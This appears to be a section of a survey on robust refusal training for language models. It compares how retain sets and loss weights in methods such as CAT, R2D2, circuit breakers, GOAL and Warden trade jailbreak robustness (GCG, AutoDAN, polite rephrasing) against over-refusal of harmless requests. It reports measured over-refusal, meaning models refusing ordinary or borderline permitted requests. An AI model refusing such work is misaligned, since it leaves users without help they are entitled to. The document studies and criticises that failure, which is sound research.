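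The harmful data also affected how well the retain set worked. With the same harmless examples, Llama-3-8B refused 49% of the jailbreak-style prompts after training on the hardest harmful prompts and 30% after training on random ones. The hardest prompts are presumably the best disguised, and so hardest to distinguish from harmless prompts in the same style. A retain set that works with one set of harmful prompts may therefore be too weak for another. This matters for robust refusal training, where the attacker keeps looking for prompts the model fails on.

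Gupta and colleagues did not combine the harmful prompts with generic conversations, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the jailbreak style. The closest evidence in robust refusal training is from Yousefpour and colleagues, who saw an improvement when they retrained circuit breakers with jailbreak-style harmless data, but they also changed other settings.

### Amount, similarity and answer quality

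A larger retain set usually changes more than the number of examples. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,000 harmful requests for ordinary safety fine-tuning of reasoning models, each paired with a chain of reasoning that refers to a written safety policy. The trained models refused too many borderline prompts, so the researchers had GPT-4o write harmless variants with a similar structure. DeepSeek-R1 answered them, and GPT-4o graded the answers for safety, reasoning and willingness to help. The 915 examples that received full marks became a retain set.

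Wang and colleagues added 100, 500 or all 915 of these examples to the harmful requests. They averaged the results over two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | XSTest compliance (%) | Safe responses to harmful prompts (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful requests | 68.9 | 94.0 | 56.3 |
| + up to 915 harmless variants | 78.1 | 90.3 | 57.2 |

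The compliance score, which counts a partial refusal as half an answer, rose by 9.2 points, and safety fell by 3.7. Before any safety training, the two models averaged about 58.4% on the reasoning tests, so the harmless variants recovered almost half of the 2 points lost to the harmful data.

This doesn't isolate the effect of amount. Adding 915 examples lowers the share of harmful data from 100% to 52%. It also lengthens training from 40 updates to about 75, because the models train on all the data five times in batches of 128.

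In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the total at 1,000 examples and varied the mix. Their method also trains reasoning models by ordinary fine-tuning. The "adversarial" part consists of mistakes written into the reasoning, with no attacker involved. In harmful examples, the reasoning drifts towards compliance and is then corrected, while in harmless ones it starts towards refusal, then recognises that the request is safe and leads to a helpful answer.

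A larger share of harmless examples reduced over-refusal but allowed more attacks to succeed. Zhu and colleagues chose 200 harmless and 800 harmful examples. After training on this mix, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 18.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 16.8% before training and 42.0% after training on STAR-1's harmful requests alone. The 200 harmless examples may explain much of the difference between 18.0% and 42.0%, but the corrected mistakes could also have helped.

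Neither experiment varies the number of different harmless examples while keeping their share and the length of training fixed, so neither shows whether a developer needs more examples or could repeat a few. In robust refusal training, Lu and colleagues greatly reduced over-refusal with 50 to 500 borderline prompts, so a small number can be enough.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested similarity more cleanly by rewriting its matched examples to be less like the harmful prompts and training the uncensored Llama-3 on each version. A level 2 rewrite may drop one person, object, event or action, and a level 3 rewrite may drop any number of these.

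| Retain set | Everyday requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original matched examples | 21.1 | 8.0 |
| Level 2 | 54.6 | 3.5 |
| Level 3 | 60.3 | 4.2 |

Rewriting the matched benign examples to drop a single detail raised refusals of everyday requests from 21% to 55%. Each original example differs from its harmful counterpart almost only in intent, so the model has to use intent to tell the two apart. When the rewrite drops a detail, the model can use that detail instead.

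Level 3 also did almost as well as Alpaca, even though Alpaca's set was about 90 times as large if the researchers made one rewrite for each original. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model refused 57.2% of the same requests. Many dissimilar examples seem to have been a poor substitute for similar ones. This is strong evidence that similarity matters, but it comes from one model and one kind of ordinary fine-tuning.

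The effect of reference answer quality has been harder to isolate, at least for helpful answers. Wang and colleagues compared two sets of 1,000 examples, one with full marks from GPT-4o and the other with an average of 7.7 out of 10. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the better set raised the share of safe responses from 83.9% to 93.3%, while the reasoning score barely changed, from 57.7% to 57.4%. Both sets consisted of harmful requests, so the comparison shows the effect of better refusals but not of better answers to harmless requests. A direct test would keep the prompts and refusals fixed and change only the helpful answers.

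Using the model's own answers in the retain set, as *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* does, can exclude the borderline prompts that the model most needs to learn to answer. Gupta and colleagues sampled four answers to each harmless prompt and discarded the prompt if all four were refusals. Llama-3-8B refused 17.5% of the time. About 9% of the prompts received four refusals, whereas only about 0.1% ($0.175^4$) would have if every prompt had been equally likely to be refused. The model therefore refused some prompts almost every time, and the filter removed them. A developer could keep these prompts by taking the answers from another model, as Wang and colleagues did.

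### Mathematics, code, tools and other languages

A retain set of general conversations may contain little mathematics or code. Training the same model with and without examples from one domain would directly test whether this matters. None of these studies did this, but several tested skills that their retain sets did not target.

In the trigger experiments, models trained on matched examples refused at most 1% of mathematics problems and 5.4% of database requests. The paper suggests that the model can easily tell from context when words such as "drop" and "execute" are alarming and when they are normal database terms. That can't explain the result on GSM8K, which consists of school word problems. A simpler explanation is that the matched examples made the model less inclined to refuse in general. The figures count only refusals, not whether the answers were correct.

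Zhu and colleagues measured correctness after ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples alone. DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy went from 92.8% to 93.4% on one mathematics test, from 51.3% to 49.3% on a harder one and from 37.6% to 36.5% on code. Qwen3-4B lost between 0.6 and 1.9 points on the same tests. These models therefore did not need targeted mathematics and code examples, perhaps because the training was short.

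Robust refusal training has given less consistent results. In tests by Le and colleagues, LAT with a retain set from UltraChat cut Llama-3's GSM8K score by almost 30 points, while circuit breakers with a similar retain set left it almost unchanged. The two methods use different benign and refusal losses, so the retain data can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence on code is mixed, even for a single method. Lu and colleagues trained models with circuit breakers and X-Boundary to resist multi-turn jailbreaks, and no model lost more than 1.3 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The same models lost 4 to 7 points after plain fine-tuning on refusals. Yet Yousefpour and colleagues found that the released Mistral circuit-breaker model had lost almost half of its code score. Developers who care about code should test it, even if their method preserved it in another study.

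For tool use, in which a model carries out requests by calling functions, such as one that sends an email, Zou and colleagues generated harmful requests for the circuit-breaker set and used an existing dataset of harmless function calls as the retain set. Llama-3's score on a function-calling test rose slightly, from 74.8% to 76.0%, and its compliance with harmful requests fell from 58% to 8%. When an attacker forced the model to begin with a function call, compliance fell from 82% to 14%. The combined data clearly worked, but it isn't clear how much the harmless function calls contributed, because no run left them out.

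Languages other than English have received the least attention. Zou and colleagues translated harmful requests into six languages, including Italian, Thai and Zulu, and found that circuit breakers reduced the average success rate against Llama-3 from 19.3% to 3.5%. But they tested over-refusal only on English requests. If circuit breakers also made the model refuse harmless requests in Thai, or answer them with nonsense, these tests would not have detected it.

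## Weighting the benign loss against the refusal loss

Even a well-chosen retain set does little to keep the model useful if the refusal loss overwhelms the benign loss. The weight $\lambda$ in the total loss, $L_{\text{refusal}} + \lambda L_{\text{benign}}$, is meant to prevent this, but it is a poor indicator of which loss influences the model more.

### Why equal weights do not mean equal influence

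Training follows the gradient of the total loss, so each loss affects the model through its gradient, not its size. The balance between the two losses also shifts during a run, because the refusal gradient shrinks as the model learns to refuse and grows again whenever the attacker finds a prompt that works.

The balance between the losses can also depend on the make-up of each batch. CAT gives the benign loss a weight of 1 and the toward and away losses 0.5 each, and its batches contain 56 harmless and 8 harmful examples. The published formula averages each loss over its own examples, so the benign loss has twice the weight of the toward loss. If a program instead summed the losses over all the examples and divided by 64, the benign loss would have a total weight of 56/64 = 0.875 and the toward loss 0.5 × 8/64 = 0.0625, a ratio of 14 to 1 with the same coefficients.

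Answer length has a similar effect. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong) sums both losses over tokens, so a 200-token helpful answer contributes ten times as many terms as a 20-token refusal. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but it gives the first token, where the model usually chooses between answering and refusing, a weight of 1/20 in the refusal and only 1/200 in the helpful answer.

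Only the ratios between loss weights matter much with an optimiser such as Adam. Adam rescales its updates by the recent size of the gradients, so doubling every weight leaves training almost unchanged. Xhonneux and colleagues say CAT uses the same weights as R2D2, but R2D2's published algorithm adds its three losses unweighted, so the benign loss has twice the relative weight in CAT that it has in R2D2.

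If a method has two benign losses, their weights also determine what the model learns to imitate. Suppose a LAT run weights the toward loss, the away loss and cross-entropy on written answers at 1.0 each, and a KL penalty at 0.5. In the Linux example, the dataset's answer begins with "Open", while the original model begins with "Use" 70% of the time, "Open" 20% and "Sorry" 10%. The weighted sum of the two benign losses is lowest when the trained model matches a mixture of two-thirds dataset and one-third original model, beginning with "Open" 73% of the time, "Use" 23% and "Sorry" 3%.

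### Two away losses

R2D2 pushes down the probability $p$ of a harmful answer by minimising $-\ln(1-p)$, while CAT minimises $\ln p$. Suppose a single logit $z$ controls this probability, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $p$ for R2D2's loss and $1-p$ for CAT's.

| Probability of the harmful answer | Gradient of $-\ln(1-p)$ | Gradient of $\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
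| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

The gradient of R2D2's loss vanishes once an attack fails, whereas the gradient of CAT's loss starts weak, then reaches full strength and stays there however improbable the harmful answer becomes.

Because $\ln p$ has no lower limit, the total loss can keep falling while the model gets worse at answering harmless requests. With CAT's weights, lowering $\ln p$ by 2 offsets a rise of 1 in the benign loss.

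R2D2's loss should therefore preserve usefulness better, but when Xhonneux and colleagues tried it in CAT, the trade-off between robustness and usefulness was considerably worse. They could not find a model that was robust and still had some usefulness, and they give no figures or explanation.

The poor result may be due to the length of the harmful answer. If an attack raises the probability of each of 20 tokens to 0.7, the probability of the whole answer is $0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$. R2D2's loss, applied to the whole answer, then has almost no gradient, even though the attack is close to working. CAT's loss is a sum over tokens, and each term has a gradient of 0.3. Applying R2D2's loss to each token separately would avoid the problem. R2D2 produced a partly robust and fairly useful model with its loss, so the poor result may be specific to CAT.

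### Cut-offs

In early experiments with CAT, the away loss tended to dominate training, and models that took it to extremes stopped answering harmless requests. The toward loss caused similar problems. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore gave each loss a cut-off $c$, below which it becomes almost flat:

$$L = \begin{cases} L' & \text{if } L' > c \\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,L' & \text{if } L' \le c \end{cases}$$

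where $L'$ is the original loss. Below the cut-off, the gradient is a thousandth of its former size, so the benign loss counts a thousand times as much relative to it.

For most models, the cut-off is −5 for the away loss and 0.5 for the toward loss. If these are averages per token, training largely stops lowering the probability of the harmful answer when a typical token reaches about 0.7%, and largely stops raising the probability of the refusal when a typical token reaches about 61%. Lowering the away loss from −1 to −5 reduces the total loss by 2. Lowering it by another 4 reduces the total by only 0.002, which is too small to offset much damage to harmless answers.

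The paper's main text reverses the two inequalities, which must be a mistake. As printed, an away loss of −1 would have almost no gradient, and the full gradient would apply only below −5, where it should stop. The appendix describes clamping values below the cut-off, as in the formula above. The settings for CAPO, the variant without harmless data, are consistent with the appendix. Its cut-offs are $-\infty$ for the away loss and 0 for the toward loss, which have no effect because neither loss can fall below them. With the inequalities as printed, these cut-offs would flatten both losses completely.

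HARC's refusal loss stops pushing the hidden states along its two directions once their cosine similarity with each direction reaches a set margin. Chua and colleagues give the KL penalty the largest weight of their four losses because they think fine-tuning damages capability more easily than any other property. A large KL weight probably restrains the refusal training less than its size suggests, because the penalty barely resists small changes.

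### The circuit-breaker schedule

Circuit breakers change the weights during training. At step $t$ of $T$, Zou and colleagues set the weight of the rerouting loss, $c_s$, and that of the retain loss, $c_r$, to

$$c_s = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

The two weights always add up to $\alpha$. The retain loss starts with no weight, so training can first disrupt the harmful states and then increasingly protect the harmless ones.

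The two losses have equal weights at the end of training but affect the hidden states by different amounts. The retain loss is a distance, so its gradient has length 1 wherever the state has moved. The gradient of the cosine in the rerouting loss has length $\sin\varphi / \|h\|$, where $\varphi$ is the angle through which the state has turned and $\|h\|$ is the state's length. For a state of length 5, such as (3, 4) in the earlier example, this gradient's length is at most 0.2. The table shows each gradient multiplied by its weight for $\alpha = 10$ and $T = 150$.

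| Step | Rerouting weight | Retain weight | Strongest possible rerouting push | Retain push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

In this example, the weighted gradient of the retain loss is at least as large as that of the rerouting loss from step 50 onward, even though the retain loss has only a fifth of the rerouting loss's weight at that step. If the hidden states had larger norms, this would happen earlier.

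At step 0, the rerouting loss has zero gradient despite its weight of 10, because the trained and original states are still identical and their cosine similarity is at its maximum. Tiny numerical differences are presumably enough to start the rotation.

### Varying the weight

Few studies seem to vary the benign weight and measure both robustness and over-refusal, and most of the methods covered so far have results for only one set of weights. Coalson and Hong ran such a sweep, training Gemma2-2B with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The runs at 0 and 2 are the ones compared earlier, where the benign loss more than doubled compliance with harmless prompts and raised attack success by less than 2 points. The trade-off was steepest below 1, the value they chose. For this model, including a benign loss mattered far more than its exact weight, but that might not hold for a stronger refusal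 loss or a larger model.

The way developers choose a final model can also favour one goal over the other. Coalson and Hong kept the checkpoint with the lowest attack success on 50 held-out harmful prompts, and Zou and colleagues chose their settings by results on a validation set of attacks. Neither criterion measures refusals of harmless requests, so using either one to choose $\lambda$ would tend to favour values that are too small.

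A second sweep comes from ordinary safety fine-tuning. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline prompts. They lowered the weight of the harmful examples from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, which raises the relative weight of the harmless ones. They also tried several ways of changing the gradients without changing the example weights. In the table, compliance is the average over five sets of borderline prompts, and the last two columns give the share of safe responses to harmful prompts.

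| Training | Compliance with borderline prompts (%) | JailbreakBench, safe (%) | Four other harmful sets, safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 96 | 99.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.5 | 96 | 97.9 |
| Harmful weight 0.75 | 86.9 | 91 | 93.6 |
| Harmful weight 0.5 | 87.5 | 86 | 87.8 |
| PCGrad | 85.2 | 96 | 97.7 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 86.2 | 95 | 98.1 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 87.4 | 95 | 98.1 |
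| Projection and contrastive loss | 90.9 | 96 | 98.6 |

Halving the weight on the harmful-data loss wasn't worthwhile, because it raised compliance by only 2 points and cut safe responses by about 10. Ordinary fine-tuning had already raised compliance by almost 24 points, probably because its data included borderline prompts with helpful answers.

### Projecting gradients

Chen and colleagues' own method, GOAL, keeps the full weight on harmful examples and changes the gradients of the borderline ones. It builds on their finding that the gradients of different harmful examples are very similar, so a few directions capture most of them. These are directions in the space of the model's parameters, unlike the refusal direction, which lies in the space of hidden states. The method has four steps:

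1. It computes the gradient of the refusal loss for each harmful example and stacks these gradients into a matrix.
2. A singular value decomposition finds the ten directions that account for most of the matrix. These become the columns of $V$.
3. During training, the method replaces the gradient $g$ of each borderline example with $g - VV^{\top}g$, which removes the part that lies along the ten directions. Gradients of harmful and ordinary examples stay the same.
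4. It adds a contrastive loss, with a weight of 0.1, that separates the final hidden states of harmful and borderline prompts.

The earlier model with two features shows what the projection does. Its parameters are $(b, w_1, w_2)$, for the baseline, sensitive wording and harmful intent. A harmful example raises them along $(1, 1, 1)$, and a borderline example with a helpful answer lowers them along $(1, 1, 0)$. Projecting out the harmful direction turns the borderline update from $(-1, -1, 0)$ into $(-\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$. The two updates change the model's refusal scores as follows:

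| Update on a borderline example | Ordinary chat | Borderline prompt | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Projected | −1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |

The original update also makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The projected update avoids this by moving weight from wording to intent, but it lowers the borderline score only a third as much.

The projection also doesn't stop harmful examples from raising the borderline score, because it leaves their gradients unchanged. Its benefit may come later in training, once the model refuses harmful requests and their gradients become small. Projected updates on borderline prompts don't weaken those refusals, whereas ordinary updates do, which makes the gradients from harmful examples grow again and brings back their side effects.

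A more general technique, PCGrad, removes part of a gradient only when the gradients for two goals point in opposing directions. It did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues explain that the coupling they describe can exist without the gradients conflicting. Refusing and answering have exactly opposite gradients in the two-feature model, but in a language model the gradients for a refusal and a helpful answer can partly agree, since both train the model to write fluent text.

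The controls cast some doubt on how much the projection contributed. Projecting against ten random directions lowered average compliance from 85.5% to 81.1%. It should have changed almost nothing, because ten random directions in a space of millions of parameters contain almost none of any gradient. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the standard deviation of compliance on each test was less than one point when Chen and colleagues repeated ordinary fine-tuning with different random seeds. Something else probably differed between the runs, and the unexplained 4.4-point drop is more than twice the 1.9-point gain from projecting against the harmful directions.

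The complete method did better on several models. Average compliance was 85.7% on Gemma-7B, compared with 76.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 89.7% on Llama-2-13B, compared with 84.0%. On the newer Qwen3-8B, which already refused few borderline prompts, it was 95.3%, compared with 93.8%. Human raters judged 76.0% of GOAL's responses to be useful answers, compared with 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, so at least some of the extra compliance was useful.

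GOAL computes its harmful directions from a fixed set of examples. In robust refusal training, the attacks change as the model changes, and the harmful gradients would probably change with them. GOAL might then have to recompute its directions regularly, as ReFAT does with its refusal direction.

### More weight on the hardest attacks

Warden, a method that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, added to CAT and CAPO, leaves the benign loss and its weight alone. It changes how training combines the refusal losses of different harmful prompts. CAT takes their plain average, in which a few successful attacks can disappear among many failed ones. Warden instead minimises the worst weighted average that an opponent could choose, provided the opponent's weights stay within a KL divergence of $\rho$ from equal weights. For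 a batch of $B$ harmful prompts with losses $L_1, \dots, L_B$, this gives

$$L_{\text{total}} = \min_{\mu \ge 0}\Big\{\mu\rho + (\mu+\kappa)\ln\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{L_i/(\mu+\kappa)}\Big)\Big\} + \lambda L_{\text{benign}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each prompt's share of the refusal gradient is proportional to $e^{L_i/(\mu+\kappa)}$, so a smaller $\mu$ concentrates training on the hardest prompts.

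In each update, the base method generates its attacks as usual and computes a loss for each harmful prompt. Warden then sets $\mu$, either by learning it gradually along with the model or by solving for the best value. Finally, training adds the unchanged benign loss and updates the model.

Suppose four harmful prompts have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. A plain average gives each a quarter of the weight. With $\rho = 0.1$, a typical setting, the prompt with a loss of 3 gets about 46% and the others about 18% each.

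This shifts the balance with the benign loss, even though $\lambda$ stays the same. If the three easier prompts have gradients of 0.05 and the hardest has 0.9, all pointing the same way, the average refusal gradient rises from 0.26 to 0.44, which gives the refusal loss about two-thirds more influence.

The table shows results for the base method, Warden with a learned $\mu$, and Warden with a solved $\mu$. Attack success is an average over four tests: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG, and the automated attack AutoDAN. The last three columns use the 40 plainly harmless requests from the CAT paper.

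| Model and base method | Attack success, base (%) | Learned (%) | Solved (%) | Harmless answered, base (%) | Learned (%) | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
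| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 0 | 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 100 |

Warden usually made the models more robust with little loss of usefulness, but compliance with harmless requests collapsed in two cases. Zhang and colleagues discuss one, Llama-3, where the version with a learned $\mu$ stopped every attack but answered only 65% of the harmless requests. Compliance fell by more on Zephyr with CAPO. This may be because CAPO has no benign loss to oppose a stronger refusal gradient, though compliance fell little or not at all on Mistral and Llama-2 under the same method. MMLU scores changed by less than 2 points in every row, so neither collapse was detectable from them.

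Some of Warden's gain in robustness could come from a stronger refusal loss. Running CAT with a larger weight on the plain average would test this. On Mistral with CAPO, the way Warden set $\mu$ clearly mattered. Attack success was 20.6% with the solved value and 53.6% with $\mu$ fixed at 5, which was higher than without Warden. Too large a radius $\rho$ also raised attack success, perhaps because training then concentrated on too few prompts.

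### Settings that do not transfer

The best settings vary widely between models. Zhang and colleagues tuned Warden's radius separately for each model and base method, choosing values from 0.05 to 0.8. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Llama-2 for two passes through the data with an away cut-off of −7.5, and the other models for five passes with a cut-off of −5. Published values can also be ambiguous. The CAT paper gives the attack radius for Gemma and Phi-3 as 0.1 in its main text but 0.3 in its appendix.

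The same recipe can produce different trade-offs on the same model. Zhang and colleagues tested a released Llama-3 model trained with CAT and another that they trained using the public code. The released model answered 85% of the harmless requests, and GCG succeeded against it 2.5% of the time. Their own model answered all of them, but GCG succeeded 22.5% of the time. Each test had only 40 prompts, so these gaps amount to six and eight prompts.

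Circuit breakers may also need new settings for a new model, because the rerouting push weakens as the norm of the hidden states grows, while the retain push does not. If one model's hidden states at the chosen layers have several times the norm of another's, its rerouting push is much weaker relative to its retain push. Raising $\alpha$ wouldn't correct this, because it multiplies both weights. A developer would have to change the ratio between the two weights, for example by letting the retain weight grow more slowly.

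## Measuring lost capability and over-refusal

Comparing benign losses depends on measuring capability and over-refusal, and the same model can look undamaged on one test and nearly useless on another. R2D2 scored slightly higher on MMLU than a similar model without adversarial training, yet it refused more than half of a set of harmless requests. The results differ partly because the tests use different question formats.

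### The chat template

Before a conversation reaches an assistant model, a program puts the text into a fixed format called a chat template. Special markers show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The model learns to follow and refuse instructions in this format. Without the markers, it tends to continue the text as it would an ordinary document.

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that researchers were testing robustness with the chat template but capability without it, because the standard versions of benchmarks such as MMLU leave it out. A model that refused everything inside the template but continued plain text normally would stop every attack and keep its full MMLU score. Its users would get only refusals, because a real service applies the template to every message.

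To measure usefulness with the template applied, the researchers wrote 40 harmless requests in the grammatical style of HarmBench's harmful ones, which are mostly commands, such as "Give me detailed instructions on how to build a bike" and "Tell me how to kill a linux process". They checked the replies by hand. They also put 5,700 MMLU questions into the template and counted how many each model refused.

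| Model | Training | Harmless requests refused (of 40) | MMLU questions refused (of 5,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | R2D2 | 23 | 308 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 0 | 0 |
| | CAT | 0 or 1 | 217 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 1 | 0 |
| | CAT | 14 | 20 |
| | CAPO | 4 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 0 | 0 |
| | CAT | 0 | 20 |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 0 | 0 |
| | CAT | 0 | 5 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 |
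| Llama-2-7B | Original | 1 | – |
| | CAT | 2 | – |

The entry for Zephyr with CAT is uncertain because the paper reports that the model answered 99% of the 40 requests, which would be 39.6 requests.

An existing benchmark can miss over-refusal even with the template added. Phi-3-Mini with CAT refused 14 of the 40 requests but only 0.4% of the MMLU questions, while Zephyr with CAT refused almost none of the requests but 3.8% of the questions. Even R2D2 refused only 5.4% of the questions. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would lower its MMLU score from 61.7 to 58.4, assuming it would have answered the refused questions as accurately as the rest.

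Polite phrasing, which got R2D2 to tell a story, also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. It complied with 12.5% of 40 harmful requests that Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased politely, compared with 1% of plain harmful commands in tests by Mazeika and colleagues. A test set that shares the grammar of the training data can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. The 40 harmless requests share that grammar too, so they probably overstate how often R2D2 would refuse requests in other styles. MT-Bench questions use the template but are worded differently, which Xhonneux and colleagues suggest is why R2D2 still appears useful there.

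Forty requests is also a very small sample. A model that refuses none of them could still refuse up to 7% of similar requests, at the 95% confidence level.

### Ordinary and borderline requests

The WildChat test by Zou and colleagues is larger and more natural, with 500 non-toxic English requests that users had sent to GPT-4.

| Model | Training | Requests refused (%) | Number refused |
|---|---|---|---|
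| Mistral-7B | Original | 2.0 | 10 |
| | Circuit breakers | 3.4 | 17 |
| | R2D2 | 10.6 | 53 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 2.2 | 11 |
| | Circuit breakers | 6.2 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Original | 20.6 | 103 |

The increase for Mistral is only seven requests and could be due to chance. Llama-3's refusal rate nearly tripled, and that increase is almost certainly real. Zou and colleagues point out that both circuit-breaker models refused far less often than Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic. That comparison helps a buyer choose between models, but measuring how much over-refusal the training added requires comparing each model with its original version.

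*Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that the same Llama-3 model's refusal rate on OR-Bench's borderline prompts rose from 4% to 38.5%. The two tests cover different kinds of requests, so their importance depends on what a user asks. If the test rates carry over to real use, the overall refusal rate for someone with 1% borderline requests would rise from 2.2% to 6.5%, almost entirely because the model refuses more ordinary requests. For a security researcher whose requests are half borderline, it would rise from 3% to 22%.

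The choice between ordinary and borderline prompts can reverse the ranking of two defences. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 defences that developers add to a running model without retraining it. These defences have no benign loss, but they raise the same measurement problem. The ordinary prompts are real user requests from the Open Assistant dataset, and the borderline ones are the safe prompts from XSTest. The table shows complete refusals by Gemma-2-9B.

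| Defence | Open Assistant (%) | XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Perplexity filter | 44.5 | 16.8 |
| Self-Defend | 14.6 | 53.2 |

The perplexity filter blocks prompts that are too improbable, while Self-Defend has the model reflect on a request before answering it. The filter refused ordinary requests three times as often as Self-Defend did, but refused borderline requests a third as often.

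In Zhang and colleagues' tests of six models, the perplexity filter refused 43 to 45% of ordinary requests but only 12 to 20% of XSTest prompts. This contradicts their conclusion that over-refusal is consistently worse on XSTest. XSTest consists of short, clean sentences, whereas real requests can contain code, spelling mistakes and pasted text, which the filter probably scores as improbable.

The perplexity filter also did not change accuracy on school mathematics or on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the three models in the results table. The paper therefore recommends such filters as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants. But an assistant that refuses more than two-fifths of ordinary requests is a poor default, and the capability tests did not detect these refusals.

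### Training on XSTest and testing on it

XSTest appears in many retain sets and is also one of the most common tests of over-refusal. A model trained on its prompts may score well only because it has learned to answer them. It could answer all 250 safe prompts in XSTest and still refuse other borderline requests.

Zou and colleagues put XSTest in the retain set for circuit breakers and measured over-refusal on WildChat, which avoids testing on training data. Other researchers who test the released models on XSTest, as Yousefpour and colleagues did, are using prompts the models were trained on.

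Yu and colleagues, like Coalson and Hong, trained on some of the prompts and tested on the rest, but this helps only partly. Röttger and colleagues wrote the safe prompts in ten types, such as words with a second, harmless meaning, so a random split puts prompts of the same type on both sides. A model that has learned to answer a question about killing a computer process may be more likely to answer one about killing weeds.

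Experiments by Lu, Xu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much training on test prompts inflates the results. Their contrastive method, DCR, used XSTest's safe prompts in training. Depending on the model, it raised compliance on XSTest by 14 to 27 points compared with plain safety training, 1.4 to 2.5 times its gain on four other sets of borderline prompts. Differences in difficulty between the sets may explain some of that gap, but the gain was larger on XSTest for all three models.

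### Several wordings of one request

Most test sets contain a single wording of each request, so they can't show whether a refusal depends on the request or on its phrasing. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tests this with five generated paraphrases of each of 2,000 borderline prompts. On the resulting set of more than 10,000 prompts, refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen2.5-7B to 62.2% for Llama-2-13B.

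To measure consistency, the researchers took each refused prompt and found the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered. They scored each pair on differences in token embeddings, the probabilities the model gave to the tokens, and perplexity. The "confusion rate" is the share of refused prompts whose average score passes a threshold.

| Model | Prompts refused (%) | Confusion rate (%) |
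|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 62.2 | 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.65 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.66 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B refused nearly identical shares of prompts, but their confusion rates differed by a factor of 100. Anonto and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how consistently the models refuse.

However, the score is a questionable measure of consistency. It compares tokens between prompts, so it can be high only because the answered prompts use different words from the refused one. An easier measure to interpret would be the share of paraphrase groups in which a model answers some versions and refuses others. The similarity check for paraphrases was also fairly loose, and automatic classifiers judged whether they were harmless, so some refusals may have been justified.

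These are ordinary released models, and nobody seems to have run the same test before and after robust refusal training. R2D2's response to politeness suggests that the training can make refusals depend more on wording. A test with only one wording per request would miss this effect.

### What counts as a refusal

The simplest way to count refusals is to search the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". Xhonneux and colleagues used the single keyword "Sorry", which begins the fixed refusal that CAT teaches. This search would miss refusals worded differently and would count any answer containing the keyword as a refusal.

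The keyword search also misses the nonsense that circuit breakers can produce, so in the WildChat test Zou and colleagues added their perplexity check, but only for the circuit-breaker models. If that check also caught some legitimate replies, such as unusual code, it would have inflated the refusal rates of those models but not those of the originals, and the true increase could be smaller than reported. Fluent but useless replies would pass both checks and have the opposite effect.

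Xie and colleagues, who developed DeepRefusal, tested over-refusal on 200 borderline prompts, half from XSTest and half from OR-Bench. They had a language model sort the replies into direct answers, indirect answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. An indirect refusal declines the request and changes the subject, but the model was told to count gibberish as one too. The over-refusal rate combines both kinds of refusal.

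| Training | Llama-3-8B (%) | Llama-2-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Gemma-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 39.5 | 51.0 | 33.0 | 20.0 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 20.0 | 43.0 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 16.5 |
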